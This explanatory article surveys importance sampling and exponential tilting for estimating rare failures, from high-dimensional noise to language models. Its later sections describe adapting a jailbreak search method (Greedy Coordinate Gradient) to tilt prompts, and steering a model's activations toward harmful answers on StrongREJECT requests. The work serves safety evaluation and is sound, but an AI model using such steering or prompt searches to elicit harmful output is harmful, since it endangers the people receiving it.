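The true probability in the two-input problem was as low as 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ in one setting. A cross-entropy method that fitted a single normal proposal found only one of the two dominating points. It underestimated the probability by about half, even though its estimated relative error was below 5%. Arief and colleagues trained their classifier on draws from the same proposal and still obtained a valid upper bound.

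In the car-following problem, a human driver changes speed at random every four seconds for a minute, and an automated car behind must avoid a crash. A standard formula called the Intelligent Driver Model controls the automated car, so the classifier was the only neural network involved. Arief and colleagues calculated that 1,000 runs, taking about 400 seconds, would be enough to check whether the crash rate was below 10⁻⁸, compared with 3.7 months for naive sampling. But they describe the problem as only close to orthogonally monotone, so the certificate doesn't strictly apply. They also had no independent value for the crash rate, and they assumed normally distributed driver behaviour instead of fitting it to traffic data.

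### A thousand inputs

The distance to the nearest failure can be very misleading when a model has many inputs. Suppose a model has 1,000 inputs with independent standard normal noise, and fails whenever the noise vector is longer than 35. The nearest failures are at distance 35, so the exponent gives an estimate of exp(−35²/2), or 10⁻²⁶⁶. The true probability is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, which we can calculate from the chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared independent standard normal variables.

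The exponent counts only how unlikely a single point is, and there are a great many points at this distance. The probability that the noise has length ρ is proportional to

ρ⁹⁹⁹ · exp(−ρ²/2)

The exponential is the density at one point, and ρ⁹⁹⁹ is proportional to the surface area of the sphere of radius ρ. Their product peaks at ρ = 31.6. *SunBURST* (2026) gives the standard deviation of the length as about 0.71, regardless of the number of inputs. Nearly all noise vectors therefore lie in a thin shell around radius 31.6, and a length of 35 is less than five standard deviations above 31.6.

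The small-noise theorem is still true for this model, as we can see by reducing the variance of the noise:

| Noise variance, ε | True probability | exp(−d²/(2ε)) | Ratio of their logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻²⁶⁶ | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 10⁻¹⁹⁰² | 10⁻²⁶⁶⁰ | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 10⁻²⁵³⁴³ | 10⁻²⁶⁶⁰¹ | 0.95 |

The ratio approaches 1, as the theorem requires, but only for events so rare that nobody would ever need to estimate them.

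The exponent and the tilt both fail here. If we shift the mean of the noise to one point at distance 35, practically every draw is a failure, but the largest weight in 10,000 draws would almost certainly be below 10⁻¹⁹⁰, and so would the estimate.

Having many input dimensions isn't enough to cause this error, because the shape of the failure region also matters. If the model fails everywhere beyond a flat boundary at distance 5, the failure probability is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ with one dimension or a thousand, because only the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters. With a thousand dimensions, a typical noisy input is about six times as far from the original as the nearest failure, but it is still almost certainly safe. If the model instead fails everywhere outside a sphere of radius 5 around the original, nearly every noisy input in a thousand dimensions fails. The smallest adversarial perturbation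 has length 5 in both cases, so measuring its length d with an attack doesn't distinguish the two.

Structural reliability engineers have met both situations. *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026) used a proposal centred near the most likely failure to estimate the chance of a slope collapsing, and notes that such proposals remain efficient in high dimensions. Its estimate from 300 runs was 9.1 × 10⁻⁴, with an interval from 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 12.0 × 10⁻⁴. However, *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) cites Katafygiotis and Zuev, who found it practically impossible to choose a suitable proposal for strongly nonlinear boundaries.

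Katsevich and Katsevich (2025), in *Asymptotic analysis of rare events in high dimensions*, worked out when formulas based on the nearest failure remain accurate. For standard normal noise and a typical curved boundary, the square of the number of inputs must be much smaller than d². They also constructed an example in which the error is of this size, so the condition can't be weakened in general. A network with 1,000 inputs and d = 35 doesn't meet this condition, because the square of the number of inputs is 1,000,000 and d² is 1,225. Flatter boundaries allow more inputs.

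Importance sampling can correct some of the error in such formulas. *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (Wang, Katsevich and Tong, 2026) replaces the shifted normal distribution with one that follows the curve of the boundary and falls off exponentially beyond it. Li and colleagues independently designed nearly the same distribution. Wang and colleagues derived an explicit error bound that applies at a fixed level of rarity and grows only as a modest power of the number of inputs. The bound requires a smooth boundary with a single nearest point, where the boundary curves away from the sphere it touches. Our spherical example has no single nearest point, so the bound doesn't cover it.

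A different tilt does work for the sphere. The squared length of the noise is a sum of 1,000 independent terms, so Cramér's theorem applies in the limit where the number of inputs grows, rather than the limit where the noise shrinks. The theorem's exponential estimate of the failure probability is 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, only 13 times too large. The matching tilt uses the squared length as its score. It keeps the mean of the noise at zero and raises the variance from 1 to 1.225. It needs about 580 draws for a 10% relative error, compared with about 80 million for naive sampling. We could find this tilt only because we knew the failure region was a sphere.

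### Too many dominating points

A mixture of shifted normal distributions could approximately cover the outside of the sphere, but it would need more than 10²⁶² of them. Each dominating point accounts for failures in one half-space. A half-space at distance 35 has probability 1.1 × 10⁻²⁶⁸, and the event to be covered has probability 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. By the same argument, the number of dominating points for any network is at least p divided by the probability of a half-space at distance d.

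Even a very simple ReLU network can have too many dominating points to find them all. A network can compute the absolute value of an input with two ReLUs, because |x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0). Suppose it adds up the absolute values of all its inputs and fails if the total exceeds some threshold. It then has one dominating point for each combination of plus and minus signs on the inputs, which makes 1,024 points for 10 inputs, about a million for 20, and more than 10³⁰¹ for 1,000. They are all equally far from the origin, so the tester can't drop any for being farther away than the rest. The mixed-integer program grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, but the tester has to solve it once for every dominating point.

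The guarantee that needs no limit therefore holds for piecewise-linear networks whose inputs follow a known normal distribution, or a known mixture of normals, if the networks are small enough for the solver to finish and have few enough dominating points to put in a mixture. Methods for larger systems generally don't search exhaustively. Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, use adversarial attacks to find where to centre the proposal. This is much faster than mixed-integer programming, but an attack that finds one failing input doesn't prove that there are none closer or in other directions. They report accurate estimates for classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR10), but acknowledge that the method can't handle inputs as large as the photographs in ImageNet.

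Other methods fit the proposal to failures already found. Arief, Cen and colleagues developed one called Deep Importance Sampling because the earlier certificate covered only an upper bound. According to *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), it needed 43 times fewer samples than naive sampling. More recent work, such as *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) and *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026), fits more flexible mixtures. These mixtures can follow a complicated failure region more closely than shifted normal distributions can, but a good fit to the known failures doesn't rule out other failures.

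*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) keeps a formal guarantee by using a defensive mixture, which limits the weights. The method learns where a control system tends to fail, samples from the mixture, and uses the limit to calculate a high-confidence bound on the failure probability. This bound can be valid even if the learned region misses some failures. But the limit on the weights in a defensive mixture is always above 1, whereas M in the flat-boundary example was 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. A limit above 1 does not by itself guarantee more precision than naive sampling.

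## Can the prompts given to a language model be tilted?

Prompts can be tilted, even though they are sequences of tokens and a tester can't shift their mean towards the nearest failure the way they can with normal noise. Exponential tilting needs only the original probability of each prompt and a score that rises as the prompt gets closer to causing a failure. When the failure is the output of a particular token, that token's logit can serve as the score. A logit is a number that the model computes for every token in its vocabulary, and under greedy decoding the model outputs the token with the largest logit.

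Wu and Hilton, of the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), built two tilted samplers around this score and presented them at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. The samplers estimate the probability that a random prompt makes a small language model output a given target token next. Wu and Hilton used harmless target tokens, simply as a large supply of rare events whose true probabilities they could measure by brute force.

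### The experiment

The original experiment used three transformer models with one, two and four layers. Each model has a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens and represents each position in the prompt by 512 numbers, according to Parulekar and Liu (2026), who later repeated the experiment in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*.

ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* uses prompts from eight distributions and gives examples of four: strings of hexadecimal digits, Python tokens ending in a colon, random English words, and the words "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by random capitals and punctuation. In all eight, the token at each position is independent of the others, so the probability of a prompt is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

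To measure the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran the models on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts from each distribution. They picked 256 targets per distribution with measured probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and allowed each method about 2¹⁶ (65,000) model calls. With that budget, a target with probability 10⁻⁷ would appear in only about one in 150 runs of naive Monte Carlo. The measured probabilities are also rough for the rarest targets. Parulekar and Liu point out that a target with probability 10⁻⁹ should appear only about four times in 2³² prompts, giving a relative error of about 48%.

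### Tilting each token separately

The first sampler, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling, changes the distribution of each token without making the tokens depend on each other. It uses the gradient of the target logit, which gives a linear prediction of how much the logit would change if a different token stood at a given position. Let sᵢ(v) be this predicted effect for token v at position i, averaged over prompts drawn from the proposal. The proposal probability of v at that position is

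qᵢ(v) = pᵢ(v) · exp(sᵢ(v)/T) / (normalising constant)

where pᵢ(v) is the original probability and T is a temperature. A low T gives a strong tilt. (This temperature has nothing to do with the one that controls randomness in a model's output.) Since the scores depend on the proposal and the proposal depends on the scores, the sampler has to alternate between the two. It draws prompts from the current proposal, computes their gradients, updates the scores, and rebuilds the proposal.

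This is Cramér's tilt of a sum, applied to a linear approximation of the model. Suppose the target logit were exactly a constant plus s₁(x₁) + … + sₖ(xₖ), with one term for each of the k tokens. Tilting the whole prompt by this logit, with θ = 1/T, multiplies its probability by the exponential of a sum. That exponential is a product with one factor per token, so the tilted tokens are still independent:

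q(x) = product over i of pᵢ(xᵢ) · exp(θsᵢ(xᵢ) − Λᵢ(θ))

Here Λᵢ is the log moment generating function of the i-th term. The only difference from the earlier formula is that the terms may have different distributions.

A real logit isn't linear, but this doesn't bias the estimate, because the sampler computes the weight p(x)/q(x) exactly and runs the real model to check whether the target has the highest logit. A poor linear approximation increases the variance.

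The tilt works very well if the tokens contribute separately. Suppose each of 20 positions independently contains the letter "a" with probability 0.1, and a toy model outputs the target if at least 12 positions contain an "a". The target's probability is 5.8 × 10⁻⁸. Tilting raises the chance of an "a" to 0.6 at every position, and the sampler needs about 390 draws for a 10% relative error, compared with 1.7 billion for naive sampling.

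Now suppose the prompt is 14 random hexadecimal digits, and the toy model outputs the target if the last seven digits repeat the first seven. The probability of this is 16⁻⁷, or 3.7 × 10⁻⁹. A "3" in the first position helps only if the eighth digit is also "3", and on average it helps no more than any other digit. All the scores are equal, so the tilt leaves the original distribution unchanged. With a low enough temperature, random errors in the scores could push the proposal towards one repeated string, but the proposal would then rarely sample the others.

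### Tilting the whole prompt

The second sampler, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling, can handle such interactions because it uses the target logit of the entire prompt, M(x), as the score:

q(x) = p(x) · exp(M(x)/T) / Z

The normalising constant Z is the average of exp(M(x)/T) over the original distribution. Nobody can compute it exactly for a real model, because that would mean running the model on every possible prompt.

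The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm can draw from q without knowing Z. It takes a random walk through the space of prompts:

1. Start with a prompt x and choose one of its positions at random.
2. Compute the gradient of the target logit at that position, and draw a replacement token with a probability that rises exponentially with its predicted effect. Call the new prompt x′.
3. Run the model on x′ and accept the change with probability min(1, [q(x′)·φ(x|x′)] / [q(x)·φ(x′|x)]), where φ(x′|x) is the chance of suggesting x′ from x. Otherwise stay at x.
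4. Repeat, discarding an initial stretch of the walk that still depends on the starting point.

Z appears in both q(x′) and q(x), so it cancels. In the long run, the walk visits each prompt x in proportion to q(x). Wu and Hilton adapted the second step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method attackers use to find jailbreaks by swapping tokens one at a time.

The walk doesn't need Z, but the importance weight does, because p(x)/q(x) equals Z·exp(−M(x)/T). The same walk can provide an estimate of Z. Weights always average to 1 under the proposal, so the average of exp(−M(x)/T) along the walk tends to 1/Z. Substituting this gives

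estimate = (sum of f(x)·exp(−M(x)/T)) / (sum of exp(−M(x)/T))

where f(x) is 1 if the model outputs the target and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call this self-normalised importance sampling. It has some bias in short runs, which disappears as the walk gets longer.

The denominator can be very hard to estimate because it depends mostly on ordinary prompts with low target logits, which a strong tilt makes rare. The example with repeated digits shows this if we use the number of matching pairs as the score. Each of the seven pairs then matches independently under the tilt, with a higher probability than before. The table assumes independent draws from q, so an actual walk would need more draws because its successive prompts are similar.

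| Chance that a pair matches under the proposal | Share of draws that fail | Draws for 10% relative error, Z known | Draws for 10% relative error, Z estimated from the same draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 (original) | 0.0000004% | 27 billion | 27 billion |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 12,700 | 18,000 |
| 0.9 | 48% | 109 | 400 million |

The mild tilt works well with or without a known Z. Of the original prompts, 64% have no matching pairs, but with the strong tilt only one draw in ten million has none. A run of 10,000 draws will almost certainly miss the prompts without matching pairs, so the denominator is too small and the estimate is usually more than ten times too high.

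### The form of the tilt and the missing proof

There is a reason to use an exponential that doesn't depend on any limit theorem. ARC notes that the tilt maximises

(average score under q) − T · KL(q, p)

over all distributions q, where KL(q, p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from the original distribution. To see why, write q_T for the tilted distribution. Substituting its formula shows that the expression equals T·ln Z − T·KL(q, q_T). The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is largest when q = q_T. So among all distributions with the same average score, the tilt stays closest to the original.

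But that doesn't guarantee a low-variance estimate of the failure rate. For a sum of independent terms, the classical proof of efficiency starts with an upper bound on the weights, and this step also works for a language model. If every prompt that produces the target has a target logit of at least a, none of these prompts can have a weight above Z·exp(−a/T). The proof then uses Cramér's theorem to show that this bound shrinks at the same exponential rate as p. This second step doesn't carry over, because a transformer's logit isn't a sum of independent terms and a single target token doesn't belong to any natural sequence of increasingly rare events. Wu and Hilton therefore take the form of their tilt from the classical theory but have no proof that it is optimal, and their evidence that it works is experimental.

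Large-deviation theory doesn't determine the temperature either. For a sum, the tester chooses θ so that the tilted mean equals the threshold. Here the target's logit has to exceed the highest other logit, which varies from prompt to prompt, so there is no fixed threshold. Wu and Hilton instead tried several temperatures on less rare targets.

For the same reason, a prompt that raises all the logits by the same amount gets a higher score, even though the target is no closer to having the highest logit. Scoring prompts by the difference between the target's logit and the highest other logit would avoid this problem. Parulekar and Liu use this difference as the score in their method, which applies multilevel splitting to the model's internal activations.

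### Estimates without a failing prompt

Wu and Hilton compared the two tilts with two methods that don't need to find a prompt that produces the target. Both run the model on ordinary prompts, fit a probability distribution to its internal numbers, and extrapolate into the tail.

The simpler one, Gaussian Logit Difference, serves as a baseline. For each prompt, it records the target logit minus the largest logit, which is zero if the target logit is the largest and negative otherwise. It then fits a normal distribution to these differences and uses a slightly modified formula to calculate the chance of a value of zero or more. A normal approximation that is accurate near the mean can be badly wrong in the tail, as in the earlier example with 25 coins.

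Quadratic Logit Decomposition works with the vector of activations from which the model computes its logits. It rescales these activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then splits each vector into a part a along one chosen direction and a remainder b. If the two parts were independent, any a could occur with any b, so n prompts would provide n² combinations. The method reports the share of these combinations that would produce the target. With 2¹⁶ prompts there are 2³² combinations, which equals the number of prompts in the brute-force measurement, and a sorting trick avoids checking them one at a time.

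The method works best if both parts contribute about equally to the rare output. Suppose the target needs an unusual a and an unusual b, each with probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The joint probability is then 10⁻⁹, but 2¹⁶ prompts contain about two examples of each unusual part, and recombining them produces the target. If the target instead needed only an a with probability 10⁻⁹, the sample would almost certainly not contain one, and recombination couldn't create it.

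Wu and Hilton chose the direction of the shortest rescaled activation vector that produces the target. This vector is the dominating point from large-deviation theory, applied to the activations instead of the input. The model outputs the target if the target's logit is at least as large as every other logit, and each of these comparisons is a linear inequality in the activations. The failure region is therefore convex, so it lies entirely on the far side of the plane through its nearest point. If the activations were normally distributed, sampling them from one shifted normal distribution would be logarithmically efficient. But real activations have much heavier tails. Parulekar and Liu also note that rescaling makes the two parts uncorrelated but not necessarily independent, and found that the method tends to overestimate the probabilities of the rarest targets.

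### Measuring the error

An ordinary squared error would depend almost entirely on the most common targets, so Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss instead:

loss = p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

where p is the true probability and p̂ is the estimate. The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. (ARC's post prints this ratio the other way up, which would reverse the penalties below.)

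| Estimate | Loss |
|---|---|
| Twice the true value | 0.19 |
| Half the true value | 0.31 |
| Ten times the true value | 1.4 |
| A tenth of the true value | 6.7 |
| A hundred times the true value | 3.6 |
| A hundredth of the true value | 94 |
| Zero | infinite |

The loss is higher for underestimates than for overestimates, which suits a safety test. It is also a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster who is unsure of p minimises the expected loss by reporting the mean of their beliefs about p.

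The infinite loss was a practical problem because the methods often returned zero. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton passed each estimate x through a fitted curve, a·xᶜ + b. Parulekar and Liu explain that Wu and Hilton chose the three constants to minimise the loss, separately for each method and input distribution. They used leave-one-out cross-validation, correcting the estimate for each target with constants fitted to the other targets.

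This correction needs the true probabilities of many similar targets, which a tester trying to estimate an unknown failure rate doesn't have. It also makes an estimate of zero look more informative than it is, by replacing it with b, a guess learned from those true probabilities. If a method always returned zero, the correction would turn every estimate into the best constant guess. If the true probabilities were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, that constant would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ and its average loss only 2.4, about the same as for an estimate five times too low. A tester could fit the correction to more common outputs instead, but would have to assume that the method makes the same errors on rarer ones.

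With the correction, both tilts had lower losses than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which did better than the Gaussian baseline. The baseline was barely better than a constant guess, and naive sampling effectively scores the same as a constant guess. The independent-token tilt did better on the smaller models and the joint tilt on the larger ones. ARC attributes this to larger models being further from linear and responding more to combinations of tokens, as in the example with repeated digits. But the largest model had only four layers, and the results varied considerably between the eight distributions.

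Parulekar and Liu scored the methods without the fitted correction, on a new selection of 256 targets. They used a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero and, in the version shown here, penalizes overestimates and underestimates about equally. By their formula, a tenfold error gives a loss of about 3, while an estimate of zero for a target with probability 10⁻⁷ gives a loss of about 330.

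| Prompt distribution and model | Independent-token tilt | Joint tilt | Quadratic Logit Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal, 1 layer | 539 | 118 | 53 |
| Hexadecimal, 2 layers | 1,141 | 137 | 66 |
| Hexadecimal, 4 layers | 1,520 | 309 | 46 |
| "Camel", 1 layer | 149 | 660 | 126 |

Quadratic Logit Decomposition has the lowest loss in every row, reversing the original order. Both tilts often returned zero for the rarest targets because they found no prompt that produced those targets. The correction had hidden much of the resulting loss. Parulekar and Liu had also fixed a bug that made the published code for Quadratic Logit Decomposition reject some valid solutions, so the method performs better here than it did originally. In the one-layer model, the joint tilt is better on hexadecimal prompts and the independent-token tilt is better on "camel" prompts, so which tilt works best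 doesn't depend only on model size.

The tests also differ greatly from most failures that a developer would worry about. ARC acknowledges that a simple filter could block an unwanted single token, while harmful behaviour usually takes many tokens or a series of actions. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes this line of work as typically restricted to specific output features. The tokens in real prompts also aren't independent, and the tester can't calculate the weights without knowing the prompt distribution. No tilt would help if the model's output worked like a cryptographic hash, because the tester couldn't tell how close an input was to producing a given output.

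### A cheaper walk, and GPT-2

Each step of the joint tilt's random walk requires a forward pass through the model to compute the logit and a backward pass to compute the gradient. *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, a 2026 workshop paper by Cao, Betancourt and colleagues, tries to avoid running these passes on suggestions that the walk would reject. Its method, which statisticians call delayed acceptance, first screens each new token with a quick test based on the gradient it already has, and runs the model for a second test only if the token passes. If the second test corrects for the first, the walk still visits prompts in proportion to q.

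On 350 targets, the screening reduced the running time by 16.4% for the one-layer model, and it also saved time for the two-layer and four-layer models. Cao and colleagues report a mean squared error comparable to that of the original method, but unless they computed it from logarithms, it mainly reflects errors on the more common targets.

They then tried both versions on GPT-2, and both gave estimates far from the truth. Cao and colleagues suspect that the estimates are too low because the walk rarely reaches prompts that produce the target when it is limited to 2¹⁶ model calls and the probabilities are around 10⁻⁹. If so, running each step a sixth faster will make little difference.

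### Learning the tilt from failures

A tester can also learn a tilt from failures already found, without using logits or gradients. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this with nine school mathematics word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. They turned each problem into a template with slots for names, objects and numbers. Filling the slots in different ways gave about 100,000 versions of each problem, all equally likely. The model answered each version K times, and a version counted as a failure if the majority answer was wrong or the vote was tied.

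The failures were heavily concentrated. One problem asks how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort, 82% of its failures on this problem occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 81% of the failures on another template involved the number 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find a proposal in which the slots are independent. In each of ten rounds, they drew prompts from the current proposal, recorded the failures, and calculated the weighted share of failures with each value in each slot. They then moved the proposal a tenth of the way towards those shares. After the last round, they mixed in 10%, 30% or 50% of the original distribution to guard against very large weights.

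The result has the same form as the independent-token tilt, because any proposal with independent slots is an exponential tilt whose score is a sum of one number per slot. Wu and Hilton calculate those numbers from gradients, while Kim and colleagues learn them from failures.

Their measure of success was the number of prompts needed for a confidence interval of a given width, compared with naive sampling. These are the savings with a 10% share of the original distribution:

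| Model and template | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, template 0 | 3.7 times | 6.5 times | 16 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, template 6 | 1.1 times | 2.8 times | 156 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, template 4 | 1.1 times | 1.0 times | 1.0 times |

Most savings were much closer to the low end of this range than to 156. Savings can be small even when failures are concentrated. Suppose a single slot value has an original probability of 5% and accounts for 82% of failures. If the tester raises its probability to 82% and changes nothing else, the other failures each get a weight of 5.3, which cancels the gain and leaves the variance essentially the same as for naive sampling. Raising the probability to only 33% would cut the variance by a factor of about 2.6. If the value accounted for every failure, drawing it every time would cut the variance by a factor of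 about 20.

The remaining scattered failures therefore limit the savings. Majority voting removes many of them, but it also changes what the tester measures. A majority of 16 answers can be right even when individual answers are often wrong, so the measured rate isn't the failure rate of a deployed model that answers once. Kim and colleagues expect their method to work less well without voting.

Their efficiency gains are also a best case, because they reported the most efficient combination of settings for each interval width after excluding settings whose intervals missed the true value too often. That check required an accurate reference value from extensive naive sampling, which a tester facing a new rare failure wouldn't have.

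The method distinguished between models with nearly perfect scores. With K = 16, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of the versions of template 0, compared with 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These rates correspond to about 99.9% reliability, short of the "five nines" (99.999%) in the title. For some pairs of model and template, Kim and colleagues found no failures and could report only an upper bound of 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ on the failure rate.

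The method would not work for much rarer failures because it updates the proposal only when a round contains at least one failure. The largest rounds had 100,000 prompts, so with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, all ten rounds together would have about a one in a thousand chance of containing a failure.

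## Can the model's own sampled outputs be tilted?

A tester who fixes the prompt and studies only the randomness in the model's answers knows the original distribution exactly, because the model computes the probability of every possible next token before the software draws one. The tester can therefore calculate the weight of each answer, much as a bank pricing an option can calculate the weight of each simulated price path because it chose the distribution of the noise.

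### The weight of an answer

Suppose an answer consists of L tokens, y₁ to y_L. Its probability under the original model P is a product of L factors, one for each token given the prompt and the tokens before it. If the proposal Q also generates one token at a time, the weight is

weight = product over i of P(yᵢ | earlier tokens) / Q(yᵢ | earlier tokens)

For example, suppose a model begins its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" once in a thousand runs, and the proposal does so once in five. If their probabilities for every later token are the same, an answer that begins with "Sure" has a weight of 0.001/0.2, or 0.005.

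This weight is the discrete counterpart of the Girsanov weight for Brownian paths, and the tilt at each step may also depend on all the earlier steps. The tester has to compute both probabilities with the sampling settings that users get, because changing the temperature changes P.

The ideal proposal, which produces only failures and in their original proportions, also has a token-by-token form:

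Q*(u | prefix) = P(u | prefix) · g(prefix followed by u) / g(prefix)

Here u is a possible next token, and g is the chance that the original model will fail if it continues from the given text. When we multiply the ratios, the factors of g cancel from one step to the next, and every failing answer gets the same weight, p. But computing g means summing over all possible continuations. As Yang and colleagues point out, GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token answers. Before the first token, g equals p, the failure rate we want to estimate, so the formula is circular, like the zero-variance drift for options.

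### Small errors in long answers

Because the weight is a product, small mismatches at each token can add up to a very large one. The KL divergence from the ideal proposal to the actual one is the sum of the average mismatches at each token, measured along failing answers. Its unit is the nat, which is the unit of natural logarithms. A mismatch of 0.02 nats per token means that the proposal makes each token of a failing answer about 2% less likely, on average, than the ideal proposal does. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, the number of draws needed is around the exponential of the total:

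| Tokens in the answer | Total gap at 0.02 nats per token | Draws needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 nat | 3 |
| 100 | 2 nats | 7 |
| 500 | 10 nats | 22,000 |
| 1,000 | 20 nats | 5 × 10⁸ |

For naive Monte Carlo, the gap is ln(1/p), however long the answer is. At p = 10⁻⁹ that is 20.7 nats, so for 1,000-token answers this apparently excellent proposal would only halve the number of draws.

A good proposal therefore leaves most token probabilities unchanged. Where it gives a token the same probability as the original model, the ratio is exactly 1 and adds nothing to the gap. Text the model doesn't write adds nothing either. Yang and colleagues note that a longer prompt contributes no factors to the weight. Angell and colleagues show that the same is true of a user's later messages, provided the same simulated user writes them under both models. Hidden reasoning does count, even if the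 judge reads only the final answer, because the model samples those tokens too, so a short reply after thousands of reasoning tokens has as many factors in its weight as a very long answer.

### Sampling an exact exponential tilt

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, took their methods from statistical physics, where researchers have long used tilted simulations to study rare events. They tilted TinyStories-8M, a model with about eight million parameters that writes children's stories. For a score φ(y) computed from the whole answer, the tilted distribution is

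Q_θ(y) = P(y) · exp(θφ(y)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the average of exp(θφ) over the original model's answers. (Dorman and colleagues write the exponent with a minus sign, which only reverses the meaning of θ.) This is Cramér's tilt applied to whole answers, and ln Z(θ) is the log moment generating function of the score.

The first of the two scores was the automated readability index, which uses characters per word and words per sentence to estimate the school age needed to understand a text. A model trained on stories for small children should rarely write anything that scores like a university text, so a high score is a harmless stand-in for misbehaviour. The second score was the log-probability of the answer, which is very low for strange text and very high for text that the model predicts easily.

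No model generates answers from Q_θ directly, so they used a random walk:

1. Start with a complete answer and pick a random position in it.
2. Delete everything after that position and let the original model write a new ending.
3. Accept the new answer with probability min(1, exp(θ[φ(new) − φ(old)])), and otherwise keep the old one.

The original model writes the new ending, so its probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule. The tester needs only the text and the score, so the method works on commercial models whose owners don't reveal token probabilities.

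As with tilted prompts, the weights depend on the unknown constant Z(θ), which is hard to estimate from strongly tilted draws alone. Dorman and colleagues got around this by using a series of tilts, from weak to strong, in each direction. They then treated all the draws as one sample from a mixture, which gives each answer the weight

weight = 1 / (sum over k of α_k · exp(θ_kφ(y)) / Z(θ_k))

where α_k is the share of draws from tilt k. Each Z(θ_k) is itself an average that the pooled draws can estimate, so there is one equation for each unknown constant, and a program solves them together. Chemists developed this calculation, the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, for molecular simulations.

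A series of tilts works only if neighbouring tilts overlap. In the earlier example with seven pairs of hexadecimal digits, a tilt that made each pair match with probability 0.9 almost never produced a prompt with no matches. A tilt with probability 0.5 produces no matches in 0.8% of draws and seven matches in another 0.8%, so it can link prompts with no matches to prompts with seven. Dorman and colleagues checked that their neighbouring tilts overlapped enough.

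For each score, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* tested ten strengths of tilt in each direction and generated about 4 × 10⁸ tokens in total. It used the same number of tokens for 4.2 million ordinary answers, each a 100-token continuation of one fixed opening about a rhinoceros. Ordinary sampling produced hardly any answers in the tails, while the tilted walks reached readability scores beyond anything in the training data. According to the paper's lay summary on the conference website, the method reached answers with properties that should occur once in a hundred trillion samples.

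Successive answers in a walk are similar, so the usual formula for independent draws would give error bars that are too narrow. Dorman and colleagues instead resampled whole walks, repeating the full calculation 100 times, and used the spread of the results as a 96% confidence interval. They also discarded the first tenth of each walk and dropped any tilt strength at which parallel walks differed too much.

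Resampling can't detect an error that all the walks share, such as stopping before they reach the far tail. To check for such an error, the researchers repeated the estimate using only the first half of each walk. The result changed little over most of the range, but in the tails some changes were nearly as large as the estimate. They concluded that the tail estimates might still change substantially but were probably of the right order of magnitude. No independent check confirms this, because 4.2 million ordinary answers are too few to measure a probability of 10⁻¹⁴.

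At extreme readability scores, the model gave strange answers that a tester might not have looked for, such as a rhinoceros's name written as "Tru" followed by dozens of repetitions of "ru". The name counts as one very long word, and the model gave such text a surprisingly high probability. The walks often got stuck on such text because almost any new ending had a lower score.

Yes-or-no failures are harder to reach this way. If φ is 1 for failures and 0 otherwise, a very strong tilt gives the ideal proposal Q*, but all non-failing answers have the same score, so the score can't guide the walk from them toward a failure, and the walk finds one only by chance. Dorman and colleagues recommend tilting by a related quantity that changes gradually, such as the number of words that suggest unsafe text.

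### Steering a model towards harmful answers

Angell and colleagues studied failures much closer to those that worry developers. Their proposal distribution is the original model with activation steering, which alters the model's internal activations as it runs to make harmful answers more likely. The steered model generates answers one token at a time, so each answer's importance weight can be computed exactly, and the draws are independent.

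Stronger steering produces harmful answers more often but moves the proposal further from the original model. To limit the mismatch, Angell and colleagues mix some of the original model's probabilities into each token's distribution. They can also switch back to the original model after the first few tokens, which makes the ratio for every later token exactly 1 and helps greatly with long answers.

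Mixing at every token protects less against large weights than the defensive mixture described earlier, which limits the weight of a whole answer to 1/α. Per-token mixing limits each token's ratio to 1/α, so the limit for an answer of L tokens is (1/α)^L, or about 10³⁰ when α = 0.5 and L = 100.

They used the cross-entropy method to tune the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point on a tenth of the queries, and then used the same proposal for every query.

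The main test used the 313 harmful requests mentioned earlier, which come from the public benchmark StrongREJECT. For each request, it compared the weighted estimate from 1,000 steered-model answers with a plain count over 10,000 answers from the original model. The estimates matched the counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For probabilities around 10⁻⁴, 500 steered samples were enough, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain a harmful answer only about one time in twenty.

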